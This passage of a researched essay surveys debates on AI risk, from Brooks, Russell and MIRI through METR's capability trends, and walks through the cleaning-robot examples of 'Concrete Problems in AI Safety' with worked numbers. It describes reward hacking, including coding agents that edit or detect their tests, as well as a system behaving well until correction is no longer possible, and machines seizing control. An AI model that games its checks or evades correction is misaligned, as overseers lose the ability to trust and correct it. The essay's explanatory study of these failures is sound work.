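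MIRI was right that software can do harm without malice, and this answers much of Brooks's case. Its example of Knight Capital gives less support to the rest of Bostrom's argument, because the company's software did not resist correction and the losses stopped within an hour. For such harm to become a catastrophe, a system would also have to plan well enough to keep people from stopping it.

#### Russell's point about variables

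Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley whom MIRI quotes at length, gave the most precise reply. He wrote that the concern was the ability to make high-quality decisions, where quality means success by the measure the designer specified. That measure may not match human values.

Russell then described the mathematics of a system that chooses values for n variables when its objective depends on only k of them. Such a system will often push the other variables to extreme values, and if people care about one of those, the result may be terrible.

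The kitchen robot from the first section can illustrate this with two variables. It carries plates past the child and earns one point for each trip. Let x be the number of trips in an hour and y the clearance, in metres, that it leaves between itself and the child. A trip takes 20 seconds if the robot brushes past, and every metre of clearance adds 10 seconds of detour. An hour has 3,600 seconds, so the most trips it can make is

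x = 3600 / (20 + 10y)

| Clearance y | Trips per hour x | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 2 m | 90 | 90 |
| 1 m | 120 | 120 |
| 0.5 m | 144 | 144 |
| 0 m | 180 | 180 |

Here n is 2 and k is 1, because the score counts trips and ignores clearance. The robot scores best at y = 0, the most extreme value. The parents would gladly give up 60 trips an hour for a metre of clearance, but the score does not reflect that. A clumsy robot that needs half a metre to steer would reach only 144 trips an hour, so in this example the more skilful robot is more dangerous.

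Russell said "often" because the effect depends on a trade-off. If detours took no extra time, the robot would gain nothing by choosing 0 m over 1 m. If the child grabbed plates whenever the robot came close, the robot would keep farther away to avoid losing time, but only as far as improved its score.

A safety engineer would control the clearance with a separate scanner instead of relying on the score. The scanner would stop the robot a metre from the child, which would keep y at 1 or more and limit the robot's score to 120. This works because every engineer lists collisions as a hazard. Russell's problem still applies to any variable that nobody listed, such as the number of hours the kitchen door stays locked.

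#### Controlling the machine's hands

Russell and Brooks had both joined an online discussion of *The Myth Of AI*, an essay by the computer scientist Jaron Lanier (2014). Lanier imagined cheap, 3D-printed drones that fly around killing people, and argued that it makes little difference whether teenagers, terrorists or a computer program sends them out. In his view, the problem is the actuator, the part of a machine that acts on the physical world, which society has to find a way to control.

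Safety engineers work in much the same way, since a limit on a robot's speed applies no matter who gives the commands. MIRI's *Three misconceptions in Edge.org's conversation on "The Myth of AI"* objects that Lanier's view is like saying that humans rule the planet because of their hands. Each position seems right about some cases. Someone worried about a particular kind of drone should control the drone. But a very capable system could choose among thousands of actuators, including people it had paid or deceived, and nobody could limit them all.

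In its reply, MIRI also responded to Steven Pinker, who had said in the same discussion that people who fear AI imagine it as an ambitious male. Pinker asked why an intelligent robot would want to depose its masters. MIRI answered that taking control would help even a machine whose only goal was to calculate digits of pi, an argument known as instrumental convergence.

### Brooks on misaligned values

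In January 2015 Tony Prescott, who later chaired the Sheffield review of the British principles, joined the sceptics with *Why artificial intelligence isn't a threat to humankind* (Prescott, 2015). The dispute resumed in July 2017, when Musk called AI the biggest risk civilisation faced and asked for regulation. Axios' *Robotics experts dismiss Musk's call for AI regulation* reports how three roboticists responded at an event at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Gill Pratt, who ran Toyota's research institute, said that fears of a dystopia did not reflect what was going on. Tye Brady of Amazon Robotics said people would "always be in charge of our technology". Brooks suggested regulating the self-driving system in Musk's own cars.

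Brooks added that the people giving such warnings did not work in AI themselves. That was true of Musk and Hawking but not of Russell. Two months later Brooks in effect conceded that at least one of them did work in AI, when he criticised an unnamed researcher who had argued at the field's main international conference for work on alignment.

That criticism appears in an essay on seven mistakes people make when predicting the future of AI. Brooks (2017) treated misaligned values and evil machines as separate ideas, which he had not done in 2014, and called the second "even wronger" than the first. He accepted that poor objectives cause trouble on a small scale. After he bought an airline ticket, he kept seeing advertisements across the web for tickets to the same city, and he blamed badly designed evaluation functions. But he gave several reasons why the problem would never become a catastrophe.

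#### Would a clever machine understand the harm?

Brooks thought nothing like Bostrom's paperclip-making superintelligence could exist, because any program clever enough to subvert human society to achieve a goal people gave it would also understand that it was causing people problems.

Brooks argued that the machine would understand what people want, which is probably true but does not make it safe. The machine could predict what people would approve of and object to without using those predictions to act in their favour, just as a swindler can understand a victim's wishes very well. Brooks assumed, without arguing for it, that the machine would also adopt people's aims.

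Vanderelst and Winfield's shell-game robots show the difference on a small scale. The helper and the aggressor made the same predictions about the person and differed only in how they used them. Similarly, a kitchen robot that knew the parents wanted the door open might wait until they had gone out and then lock it.

Brooks's point does help developers. If a robot can predict objections, they could have it predict what the parents would say about each plan and drop any plan the parents would reject. They could not do this with a machine as literal-minded as Muehlhauser and Helm's genie. But somebody still has to make the robot use its predictions this way, and check that it does so even when ignoring them would earn a higher score.

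#### Would there be warnings?

Brooks also argued that superintelligence would not take anyone by surprise. Before any evil superintelligence, there would be merely annoying machines, then "the really grumpy machines", then belligerent ones somewhat less intelligent than the superintelligence. He expected people to change the machines and the world around them along the way.

This is one of the better arguments on the sceptical side, and it has persuaded people outside robotics. The security expert Bruce Schneier signed the 2023 statement on the risk of extinction from AI, then quoted Brooks's passage to explain his doubts. In *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI* (2023), Schneier expected to see new security risks coming long before they arrived. He still thought people should worry about AI and robots that act directly on the physical world, because one flaw could let an attacker into every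 machine of the same type.

The argument assumes that bad behaviour appears while machines are still weak, that people notice it, and that they remove its cause. Häggström warned that a system that expected correction might behave well until it no longer had to. Even when a danger is visible, people can take a long time to act on it. An industrial robot killed Robert Williams in 1979, and it was 2016 before ISO published its limits on how hard a robot may hit a worker.

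#### Proofs and horses

The unnamed researcher had called for ways to prove mathematically that an AI system's goals match people's. Brooks called this "a vain hope". He argued that large teams could work for years and still not prove that a 1,000-line program was safe from hackers, so nobody would prove much about a large AI system. He added that people lived with horses for thousands of years without "a single theorem about horses", though horses have desires of their own and are far stronger than people.

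He was probably right about proofs of alignment as a whole, because a proof shows that a program meets a written specification, and nobody has written a specification of human values. Narrower properties could still be proved, such as that a robot's speed limit cannot change while it is running. If alignment is impossible to prove, that is hardly a reason to worry less. Yampolskiy and Fox had also suspected that their proofs might be impossible, and concluded that some research should perhaps not go ahead.

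The horse example shows that people can live safely enough with something stronger than themselves that they understand poorly. People managed horses with fences, harness and selective breeding, much as engineers manage a factory arm with guards and good design. But horses plan less well than people, and a stable door that holds a horse would not hold a person. The catastrophic argument concerns machines that plan better than people, so the comparison does not fit them. MIRI had used a comparison with invasive species, which can drive others to extinction without hating them. That comparison has the opposite weakness, because nobody designs or tests an invasive species before releasing it.

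#### Magic and old machines

Another of the seven mistakes was to imagine future technology as magic. Brooks wrote that if somebody handed Isaac Newton an iPhone, Newton would have no idea of its limits. He might think it could turn lead into gold, and might never guess that it needs charging. Similarly, people told Brooks that he did not appreciate how powerful general AI would be, but their claim could not be refuted because nobody knew how to build general AI or what its limits would be.

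This is a fair complaint about arguments that assume a superintelligence has whatever abilities the scenario requires. But it applies equally to confident reassurance, because if the properties of general AI are completely unknown, nobody can know that it will be easy to control.

Brooks's last objection, based on years of visiting factories, was that old technology stays in use for a long time. He had seen factory computers running software from 1990, and a leading maker of factory controllers had told him that it aimed for three upgrades every twenty years. The US Air Force still flew bombers from the early 1960s. He argued that if an AI system tried to take over the world's factories to make paperclips, people sorting out the wiring by hand would be in its way "for decades to come".

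Few AI-risk writers knew factories this well, and the objection does count against scenarios in which a machine takes over the physical economy overnight. It is weaker where the work is already digital, as when Knight Capital lost its money in 45 minutes without any change to physical equipment.

### The extinction statement of 2023

By 2023 many more AI researchers had become worried. In May the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of deep learning, signed it.

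Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to a statement on the existential threat of AI* quotes Noel Sharkey, an emeritus professor of AI and robotics at Sheffield, as saying that AI poses many dangers but that "there is no existential threat or any evidence for one". He pointed to systems used in policing, job interviews and airports that were inaccurate and prejudiced against people of colour, women and people with disabilities. He said that looking for risks that might never exist distracted from these problems.

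Sharkey's examples were real harms to people. But safety engineers routinely assess risks before anyone has been hurt, and would not stop because nobody had died yet. They do need a specific hazard to assess. Nello Cristianini, an AI professor at Bath, similarly complained that the statement did not describe a single scenario that could kill eight billion people, and thought its signatories should supply one.

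Oscar Mendez Maldonado, a robotics lecturer at Surrey, was more sympathetic because he took the warning to be mainly about people misusing AI, for example to develop chemical weapons. He thought an AI takeover very unlikely with current technology. The warning itself mentions neither misuse nor takeover, so people with different fears could sign it or approve of it.

Martyn Thomas, an emeritus professor of IT at Gresham College, took the danger of takeover seriously. He asked whether many superintelligent aliens with Internet access could find a way to eliminate humans, perhaps by having someone make a series of deadly viruses. He said that if we cannot prove this is impossible, it is prudent to treat it as a threat. Winfield's complaint about faster-than-light travel has some force against this version of the argument, because nobody can prove most disasters impossible. Anyone arguing for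 action also has to show that the disaster is reasonably likely.

#### Robohub's president and other roboticists

Sabine Hauert, a roboticist at Bristol, shared much of Brooks's and Winfield's view. She was president of Robohub, the website that had carried their essays. That July she led a discussion of the statement for its sister site, AIhub (2023), where she said she worried "profoundly" about the public debate. She said researchers had spent years explaining what AI was good for, and few people would want to enter a field with a reputation for threatening human existence.

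Oskar von Stryk, a roboticist at Darmstadt, said the existential threat to humans was humans themselves. In his view, technology does nothing by itself, and everything depends on how people use it. He also thought language models lacked understanding, and that this became obvious when anyone asked them a deeper question. Hauert agreed, and said this was one reason the models were hard to use in robots.

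Von Stryk's first point resembles the British principles, which call robots tools. The point holds for a tool that does what its user wants. But in Russell's example, the parents use the robot exactly as intended, and it brushes past the child because the score leaves out clearance.

Tom Dietterich, a machine learning researcher at Oregon State University, questioned the motives for the statement. He said the organisations behind it and an earlier letter depended on donors who feared existential risk, and that AI companies might want regulation that kept out competitors. He believed Hinton and Bengio were sincere but that others might be exploiting them. These interests are a good reason to examine the claims carefully, but they do not show that the claims are false. Hauert also had an interest, since she wanted people to join her field.

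Hauert asked whether anyone in the group was really worried about extinction, and nobody said yes. Sanmay Das, a computer scientist at George Mason University, came closest. He did not put AI on the same scale as nuclear war or climate change, but said he questioned himself when people he greatly respected did. Seven or eight years earlier, he could not have anticipated how fast language technology would develop.

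Some roboticists, such as Moravec and Warwick, had long predicted that machines would surpass human intelligence. But colleagues who were used to dismissing those forecasts often seem to have dismissed Bostrom's argument too.

### How the forecasts have held up

Brooks made his forecasts unusually easy to check. In his 2017 essay, he wrote that no software could understand a one-page program as well as a student one month into a first programming class. He offered this as evidence that AI was nowhere near doing AI research.

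METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, now gives them much more demanding tasks, mostly in software, and records how long skilled people need for the same work. A model's "time horizon" is the length of task that it completes with a 50% success rate. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the longest time horizon was about an hour in March 2025. By November 2026 public models reached up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks, and the figure was doubling about every 3.6 months. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, models usually matched or beat the skilled people who tried the same tasks.

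Models still do worse on tasks where success is hard to check. METR asked models to design new tests for AI systems, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff judged none of the results useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

| Forecast or claim | Made by | Position in late 2026 |
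|---|---|---|
| No program understands a page of code as well as a beginner | Brooks, 2017 | Long out of date |
| Programs that can do AI research are a long way off | Brooks, 2017 | Models speed up the research but do not yet run it alone |
| Robots will not be smarter than humans by 2029 | Winfield, in Robohub, 2014 | Still open; likelier to hold for robots in homes than for software |
| At best, AI with a lizard's intentionality within 30 years | Brooks, in Robohub, 2014 | Due in 2044, with no agreed test |
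| Human-level robots may take hundreds of years | Winfield, in euRobotics, 2017 | Cannot be settled yet; his main reason looks weaker |

The second row is based partly on METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, probably mostly because AI was helping with the research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so outsiders cannot retrace the estimate. Nine years earlier, Brooks had used a beginner's programming class to show how far off any such effect was.

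Another of his 2017 examples became outdated just as quickly. He wrote that a program could label a photograph "people playing Frisbee in a park" but had no chance of answering whether a person can eat a Frisbee or whether a three-month-old baby can play Frisbee. Chatbots now answer such questions easily. Winfield expected a long wait because nobody understands human intelligence, but that has not been much of an obstacle in programming. Engineers trained models that outdo skilled people at many coding tasks without first working out how people do them.

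Brooks's warning about exponential trends still deserves attention. From 2003 to 2007, the memory of a $400 iPod doubled every year, from 10 to 160 gigabytes. If that had continued, a 2017 iPod would have held about 160,000 gigabytes, but the best one held 128 because people had no use for more. METR's trend could also flatten, but so far demand for software that writes software shows little sign of running out, and the trend has already continued well past the point at which the iPod trend stopped.

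#### Where Brooks stands now

Brooks has reviewed his dated predictions every January since 2018 and plans to continue until 2050. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) says he expected a "next big thing" in AI between 2023 and 2027 but had no idea it would be large language models. He acknowledges real progress in coding assistants, which he calls a narrow field. He thinks language models produce things that sound like answers, whether or not they are true.

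Brooks's forecasts about robot bodies have been much more accurate than his forecasts about software. In 2018 he predicted that before 2026 no laboratory would demonstrate a robot that could handle the stairs and clutter of almost any American home. In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, Brooks (2026) reported in the middle of that year that nobody had. He knew of no reliable demonstration of a robot that could help an elderly person out of bed or onto a toilet, and he still considers walking humanoids unsafe to stand near. He does not expect a robot that seems as attentive and faithful as a dog before 2048, or one that understands the existence of humans as a six-year-old does before 2050.

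In *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, Brooks attributes such errors to people confusing the speed of research with the speed of deployment. A new idea typically takes ten to twenty years to lead to a solid laboratory demonstration. Robots fit this pattern better than language models do. By his own account, the key paper behind those models appeared in June 2017 and nearly everyone had accepted them as the next big thing by 2023, although the neural networks they use are decades old.

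Brooks argued in 2014 that a dangerous AI would need to understand the world, understand people, and have hands. Language models have since acquired much of the first two, at least as far as people can put them into words, but robot hands remain clumsy. A dangerous AI may still be decades away if it needs hands of its own, but if it can work through computers and people, as Häggström argues, the slow progress in robot hands offers less protection than Brooks supposed.

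Brooks now predicts that companies will have to surround language models with mechanisms that keep them "boxed in", most of which nobody has invented yet. He expects these mechanisms to do more good than further training. This approach resembles how a safety engineer treats a factory arm, and also the confinement that Yampolskiy and Fox regarded as a stopgap. But Brooks wants to box models in because they make things up, so his mechanisms would have to catch mistakes, whereas Yampolskiy and Fox worried about a system that would try to escape.

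## The cleaning robot in Concrete Problems in AI Safety

In June 2016, between Brooks's two essays against fears of superintelligence, six machine learning researchers from Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016). The paper did not depend on superintelligence. It was about AI accidents, which the researchers defined as unintended, harmful behaviour that results from the poor design of an AI system. They wrote that discussing extreme scenarios could lead to needless speculation, and cited critics who had complained of this. They illustrated many of the accidents with an imaginary robot that cleans up messes in an office using common tools.

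*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* says only that the robot makes the discussion concrete, but it was a good choice. Everyone understands cleaning, and an office is full of things that a human cleaner knows not to break, soak or throw away without being told. The robot is far more capable than the Roomba that Brooks had described two years earlier, since it can recognise objects, use a mop and learn from experience. It is far less capable than Bostrom's superintelligence, so readers could take the examples seriously whatever they thought about the distant future.

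### Five ways for the robot to fail

The robot uses reinforcement learning, which means it tries actions, receives rewards and comes to favour the actions that earned more. Amodei and colleagues sort its possible failures by what went wrong in the design. The reward function may be wrong, it may be right but take too many resources to evaluate often, or the robot may do harm because of how it learns.

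"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" uses a broken vase as an example of a negative side effect. If the robot earns a reward only for moving a box across a room, it will probably knock over a vase in its way. The designer can add a penalty for breaking the vase, but the robot could also short-circuit a socket or damage a wall, and nobody can list every such possibility. The example applies Russell's point about variables that the objective leaves out to a robot in an office.

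The disabled camera is an example of reward hacking. A robot rewarded for seeing no messes could switch off its vision, cover the messes, or hide from people who might tell it about new ones. If it were rewarded for each mess it cleaned up, it could make more messes. The robot has access to the state of the office only through its sensors, so designers often have to reward an imperfect measure. The amount of bleach a robot uses might normally be a good guide to how much it has cleaned, but a robot rewarded for using bleach can pour it down the drain. This is a case of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good one when people make it a target.

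Amodei and colleagues suggest about ten partial defences against reward hacking. A cap on the reward would discourage extreme strategies, but it would not stop the robot from closing its eyes. A second AI system could look for situations that the robot rates highly and people rate poorly. Designers could also leave a deliberate loophole as a trip wire and stop any robot that used it, although a sufficiently capable robot might recognise the trap.

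The stray cellphone example is about oversight. The robot should throw away a sweet wrapper but keep a phone for its owner. People could easily tell it what to do with each object, but they don't have time to check everything it does in training. Amodei and colleagues propose giving the robot the true reward for only a small share of its attempts, so that it has to learn which easier-to-check signs predict that reward. It might learn that the answer to "is the room clean?" predicts the result of a detailed inspection, and later that checking for visible dirt works almost as well. They argue that such a robot would avoid hiding a mess under the rug, because the easier sign would then no longer match the true reward. That seems right only if the detailed inspections sometimes include looking under the rug.

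The wet mop illustrates the problem of safe exploration. The robot has to try different ways of mopping, but it should never try putting a wet mop in an electrical socket. Common learning methods sometimes choose actions at random and don't account for danger. Engineers can program a safeguard against each known danger, for example by making a helicopter that is learning to fly climb whenever it gets too close to the ground, but this becomes harder as the number of possible disasters grows. A robot can also practise in simulation or start from human demonstrations, so that it needs fewer risky experiments in the real world.

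The last problem is distributional shift, a difference between the situations in which a system learned and those in which people use it. A cleaning strategy that worked in an office might be dangerous on a factory floor. In the paper's other examples, the robot might use harsh factory cleaning products in an office, or try to wash an office pet with soap because it had never encountered one. Learning systems often remain confident when they are wrong, so Amodei and colleagues want a robot to detect unfamiliar situations and then act cautiously or ask for help.

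### The vase in numbers

Suppose the robot earns 10 points for carrying a box across the room and loses 1 point for each step. The direct path takes four steps and breaks the vase, while a detour takes six steps and leaves it intact.

- The direct path scores 10 − 4 = 6.
- The detour scores 10 − 6 = 4.

The robot therefore breaks the vase to gain 2 points. If the designer adds a penalty p for breaking it, the direct path scores 6 − p, and the robot takes the detour if p is greater than 2. This threshold depends on the layout of the room. With a penalty of 3, the vase is safe until somebody moves a desk and the detour grows to nine steps. The detour then scores 1 and the direct path 3, so the robot breaks the vase.

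A penalty for breaking the vase also doesn't protect anything else in the room. Amodei and colleagues therefore discuss a more general penalty for changing the environment, called an impact penalty. In a simple version, the robot loses λ points for every object whose place or condition has changed. Moving the box is one change and breaking the vase is another, so the direct path scores 6 − 2λ and the detour scores 4 − λ. The robot can also stay where it is and score 0.

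The detour beats the direct path if λ is greater than 2, and it beats doing nothing if λ is less than 4. Any value between 2 and 4 gives the result the designer wants.

Now suppose the robot has to wipe up three spills along the same paths, again for a total of 10 points. Each clean patch of floor counts as a change, so the direct path scores 6 − 4λ and the detour 4 − 3λ. No value of λ makes the robot take the detour that spares the vase, because the detour still beats the direct path only if λ is greater than 2, but it beats doing nothing only if λ is less than 4/3.

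| λ | Box: direct | Box: detour | Robot's choice | Spills: direct | Spills: detour | Robot's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 4 | Breaks vase | 6 | 4 | Breaks vase |
| 1 | 4 | 3 | Breaks vase | 2 | 1 | Breaks vase |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | Takes detour | −6 | −5 | Does nothing |
| 5 | −4 | −1 | Does nothing | −14 | −11 | Does nothing |

At λ = 3, the penalty that protected the vase now stops the robot from cleaning, because cleaning a floor changes it. The designer could raise the reward to 10 points per spill. The detour would then score 30 − 6 − 9 = 15 and the direct path 30 − 4 − 12 = 14, so the robot would clean the floor and spare the vase. But the designer would have to rebalance reward and penalty for each new job, which a general penalty was supposed to make unnecessary. Exempting the wanted changes would also help, but "tidy the office" doesn't specify what they are.

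### Improving the impact penalty

If the penalty measures change from the starting state, the robot also loses points for changes that people make. When someone puts a cup on a desk, the robot could raise its score by taking the cup away. Amodei and colleagues suggest comparing the office with how it would have looked if the robot had done nothing. The cup would be on the desk in both cases, so the robot would lose no points for it.

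The meaning of "doing nothing" is not always clear. A robot that suddenly stops while carrying a heavy box may drop it, much as a factory arm can sink when its power fails. The result also depends on how the designer describes the room, because a spinning fan may count as unchanged or as constantly changing.

Another idea is to penalise the robot's influence, which includes what it could do as well as what it does. Such a penalty might keep it from carrying a bucket of water into a room full of electronics. Amodei and colleagues consider a measure called empowerment, which estimates how precisely an agent can control its future surroundings. They point out that a button that cuts power to a million homes gives an agent only one bit of empowerment, because the agent can only press it or not. Penalising empowerment could even lead the robot to break the vase now to remove the option of breaking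 it later.

A year later, Leike, Martic and colleagues at DeepMind (2017) turned side effects and several related problems into small computer tests in *AI Safety Gridworlds*, using grids of at most 10 by 10 cells. In the side-effect test, an agent gains 50 points for reaching a goal and loses 1 for each step, but a box is in its way. The agent can push the box into a corner, where it is stuck for good, or take a longer path and leave the box where it can still be moved back. A second score, hidden from the agent, subtracts 10 points for a box in a corner and 5 for one against a wall.

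Leike and colleagues tried two learning programs on their tests. With some tuning, both learned to maximise the visible reward, but they did badly on the hidden scores. The researchers expected this, because neither program had a mechanism for dealing with such problems. The tests show how an incomplete reward function causes harm, but not how often the designer of a real robot would leave out something important.

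In *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020) reasoned that side effects matter because people may later want the robot to do something else in the same place, such as put flowers in a vase, which it can't do if the vase is broken. Their agent gets an extra reward for the future tasks it could still complete. Each task is worth γⁿ, where n is the number of steps it would take and γ is a number slightly below 1. If γ is 0.9 and putting flowers in the vase takes three steps, that task is worth 0.9³, or about 0.73, while the vase is intact and nothing once it is broken.

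This works better than penalising actions that the agent cannot undo. An agent making an omelette has to break eggs, and it would receive the same penalty for breaking an egg as for setting the kitchen on fire. Since it cannot make the omelette without incurring the penalty, it has no further reason to protect the kitchen.

But rewarding the agent for keeping future tasks possible can also lead it to interfere with people. If a person is eating lunch, the agent can keep more tasks possible by taking the food away. A future task involving the food might take two steps and so be worth 0.81, but it will be worth nothing once the person has eaten. Krakovna and colleagues therefore also calculate what each task would be worth if the agent had done nothing, and when events are predictable the agent gets the smaller of the two values. It earns nothing for taking the food, which the person would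 have eaten anyway. Protecting the vase is still worth 0.73, because the vase would still have been standing if the agent had done nothing.

Krakovna and colleagues proved that this removes the incentive to interfere as long as events are predictable, and in their grid tests the agent avoided both kinds of harm. They left open how to define "doing nothing", so the problem of the heavy box remains. They also did not test the method on a physical robot, which would have to predict what would happen to a real room in its absence.

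### What the paper drew from robotics and control

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016) describes safe exploration as arguably the most studied of its five problems. Teodor Moldovan and Pieter Abbeel, a robot-learning researcher at Berkeley, had already worked on exploration that keeps actions reversible and tested it in simulations of a Mars rover. Felix Berkenkamp, Angela Schoellig and Andreas Krause had developed a way to tune robots automatically within safety constraints. Martin Pecka and Tomas Svoboda had published an overview of the subject in 2014. Jacob Steinhardt, one of the 2016 paper's six authors, had also written with the roboticist Russ Tedrake about verifying that a moving system stays within a safe region.

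Control engineers contributed the idea of reachability, in which a learning system may act freely as long as a known, cautious program can still bring it back to safety. Suppose a drone is diving at 10 m/s and the cautious program can slow it by 5 m/s every second. The drone needs 10² / (2 × 5) = 10 m to stop the dive. The learning program can experiment until the drone is down to that height plus a margin, when the cautious program must take over. Integrators use much the same reasoning to decide how far from a person a factory robot must start braking.

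In their related work section, Amodei and colleagues praise engineers who mathematically verified an aircraft collision avoidance system. They add that this community had not yet paid much attention to modern machine learning, where such proofs are often impractical. In a separate paragraph on "futurists", they credit Bostrom's institute and MIRI with studying the safety of very advanced AI, though they describe MIRI's work as "at a more philosophical level".

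"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" cites 170 references, but none is a machine safety standard or a work by Veruggio or Winfield. Its authors knew robotics mainly through control theory and robot learning, not through the people who certify robots or write about their ethics. They defined accidents without referring to safety engineers' existing vocabulary.

Williams and Yampolskiy (2021), in *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures*, describe a fault called bursting that surprised control engineers working with adaptive controllers in the 1970s and 1980s. Such a controller keeps estimating how the machine it controls behaves. During a long quiet period it received too little information, so its estimates drifted. The machine then suddenly began to oscillate, which gave the controller enough information to correct itself, and everything looked normal again. Designers could not predict the fault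 because it happened only with the real machine. The cleaning robot could fail in a similar way if it learned little about an unusual day from months of routine work.

The paper is deliberately modest about catastrophic risk. Amodei and colleagues called small accidents "a very concrete threat" and said the risk of larger ones was harder to gauge. They expected practical research to help with both. A reader could therefore treat the paper as ordinary engineering or as early work on controlling superintelligence. Leike and colleagues, who built on the paper, said they had chosen their tests with very powerful AI in mind.

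### The five examples in a safety assessment

A safety engineer who applied the procedure used for the factory cell to the cleaning robot would treat the five examples very differently.

| Example | Possible harm | Place in an ISO 12100 assessment | Possible measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wet mop in a socket | Electric shock, fire | Ordinary hazard | Covered sockets, a breaker that cuts the power |
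| Office robot on a factory floor | Collision, chemical burns | Change of intended use | New assessment of the new site |
| Broken vase | Damage to property | Only if the glass or water could injure someone | Soft bumper, lower speed |
| Discarded phone | Loss of property | Usually none | Lost-property box |
| Disabled camera | None by itself | No obvious row | Separate sensor to protect people |

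The socket is the easiest case, because covered sockets and a breaker would protect people whatever made the robot put the mop there.

The whole assessment is based on the robot's intended use. Moving the robot to a factory changes that use, so the results no longer apply. A company can handle this by requiring a new assessment before anyone moves the robot. That rule would not help when the office itself changes, for example because someone brings in a dog.

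A broken vase is mostly outside the assessment, because ISO's basic machinery standard does not cover property damage. A manufacturer would still want to prevent breakages to avoid complaints and claims for damages, but would treat them as a matter of product quality.

The disabled camera doesn't fit naturally in the table because switching it off injures nobody. Disabling the camera becomes dangerous if the robot also uses it to detect people. An engineer would list that camera's failure as a hazard, but would probably expect the cause to be dust, a loose cable or a broken chip. A robot that had learned to earn points by covering its camera might do so on every shift, which would make the camera's performance level meaningless.

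However, the engineering term "systematic failure" suits a problem caused by a badly chosen reward function. It means a failure that follows predictably from a particular cause, such as a design error, and that people can remove only by changing the design or how they make or operate the product. The simplest protection would again be a separate scanner that the learning program cannot switch off.

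Standards writers have since taken up the subject. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence* (2024) is the Indian edition of an ISO and IEC report on functional safety and AI, with sections on reward hacking and safe exploration. Its example of reward hacking is an AI system that sweeps an area with a camera to detect people. The system earns more reward by following people it has already detected, so it may miss something critical elsewhere. The report proposes using an independent system to check the reward that the first one reports, or a reward function that designers train separately in advance. Amodei and colleagues had suggested similar measures eight years earlier.

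The example suits engineers better than the original one, because failing to detect a person could be fatal. On safe exploration, the report mentions service robots and unmanned aircraft, but warns that a program controlling an industrial process could be just as dangerous or worse if it experimented while connected to the real plant. The report also acknowledges that some AI technology cannot meet existing safety standards, and that no known method would make it safe enough for a safety function. If designers separate the AI completely from the safety functions, the usual standards still apply.

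### How reporters and roboticists read the paper

Chris Olah, one of the paper's two lead authors, announced it on Google's research blog in *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion* (2016). He described most earlier discussion as very hypothetical and speculative, and called the five problems "minor issues today" that would be important for future systems.

The robotics trade press reported on the paper within two days. In *Google’s Top 5 AI Safety Concerns*, Crowe (2016) mentioned the "doom-and-gloom conversations" about AI, quoted Olah and reprinted the list of five problems. He did not say whether any robot manufacturer had encountered the problems or how existing safety rules would deal with them.

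Technology reporters were more amused. Gizmodo joked that the researchers had, for some strange reason, chosen a cleaning robot over "a sentient superintelligence that wants to enslave us". The joke repeated the assumption that a dangerous machine would have to be conscious or malicious, which MIRI had tried to correct the year before.

Engadget's *Google's AI fears are adorably mundane, for now* told readers to put away their plans for underground bunkers, but it also pointed out that, unlike software, a robot that is trying new things can kill someone, and that a 330-pound machine can do a lot of damage just by falling over. This is close to how a safety engineer would think. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* itself says little about the robot's weight, speed or arm force.

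Few roboticists seem to have commented publicly on the cleaning robot. Brooks and Winfield had attacked the superintelligence argument by name, but silence about this paper does not imply a similar rejection, because it was written for machine learning researchers and did not criticise robot engineers. Some robot-learning researchers were already working on the same problems, and Chelsea Finn, one of the best known, gave the authors feedback on the paper. In 2017 Benjamin Eysenbach and colleagues published work on agents that learn to avoid irreversible actions, which Krakovna and colleagues cite together with Moldovan and Abbeel's. Such work is better evidence of interest than a press comment would have been, although it does not show what these researchers thought about catastrophic risk.

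Later work suggests some contact between robot safety and catastrophic AI risk. *Human-Robot Red Teaming for Safety-Aware Reasoning* (2025), a robotics paper partly funded by NASA, cites the Center for AI Safety's overview of catastrophic AI risks alongside reviews of robot safety that go back to 1993. A robotics paper from the time of the EURON roadmap would probably not have covered both subjects, although citing the overview does not show agreement with it.

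AI safety researchers adopted the example more readily. Williams and Yampolskiy call the paper a landmark and combine its list with theories of industrial accidents. One of these, normal accident theory, was developed by the sociologist Charles Perrow in the 1980s and holds that accidents are inevitable in systems whose parts interact in complicated ways and affect each other quickly. Using these theories was a change for Yampolskiy, who had taken little more than the name from safety engineering nine years earlier. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) retells the example with a household robot instead of an office one, and argues that established methods of software safety are not enough for AI.

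### Where the failures have appeared

Reward hacking was already happening in software in 2016. Amodei and colleagues mention programs that learned to win video games by exploiting glitches. They also describe a hardware experiment in which a computer evolved an electronic circuit to keep time. The circuit instead became a radio that picked up regular signals from a nearby computer. No designer would have thought to forbid this, and the result suggests that the physical world may offer a learning machine more loopholes than a simulation does.

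Williams and Yampolskiy examined 92 incidents in a public database of AI failures and found malicious intent of some kind in only eight. In one of the eight, a video game's AI used a bug to overpower human players. The two researchers classify the AI as arguably malicious, but the case looks more like reward hacking, since the program was only pursuing the goal it had been given. They also point out that a program that cannot hack its reward will always earn less reward than one that can. Training therefore keeps favouring the hack as long as the loophole exists.

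The problem is now familiar in AI agents that write software. An agent that is rewarded when a program passes a set of tests can change the tests, or write code that recognises them and returns the expected answers, much as a cleaning robot could cover a mess with a cloth instead of cleaning it up. The agent can easily make a huge number of attempts, and the tests are often files that it can edit.

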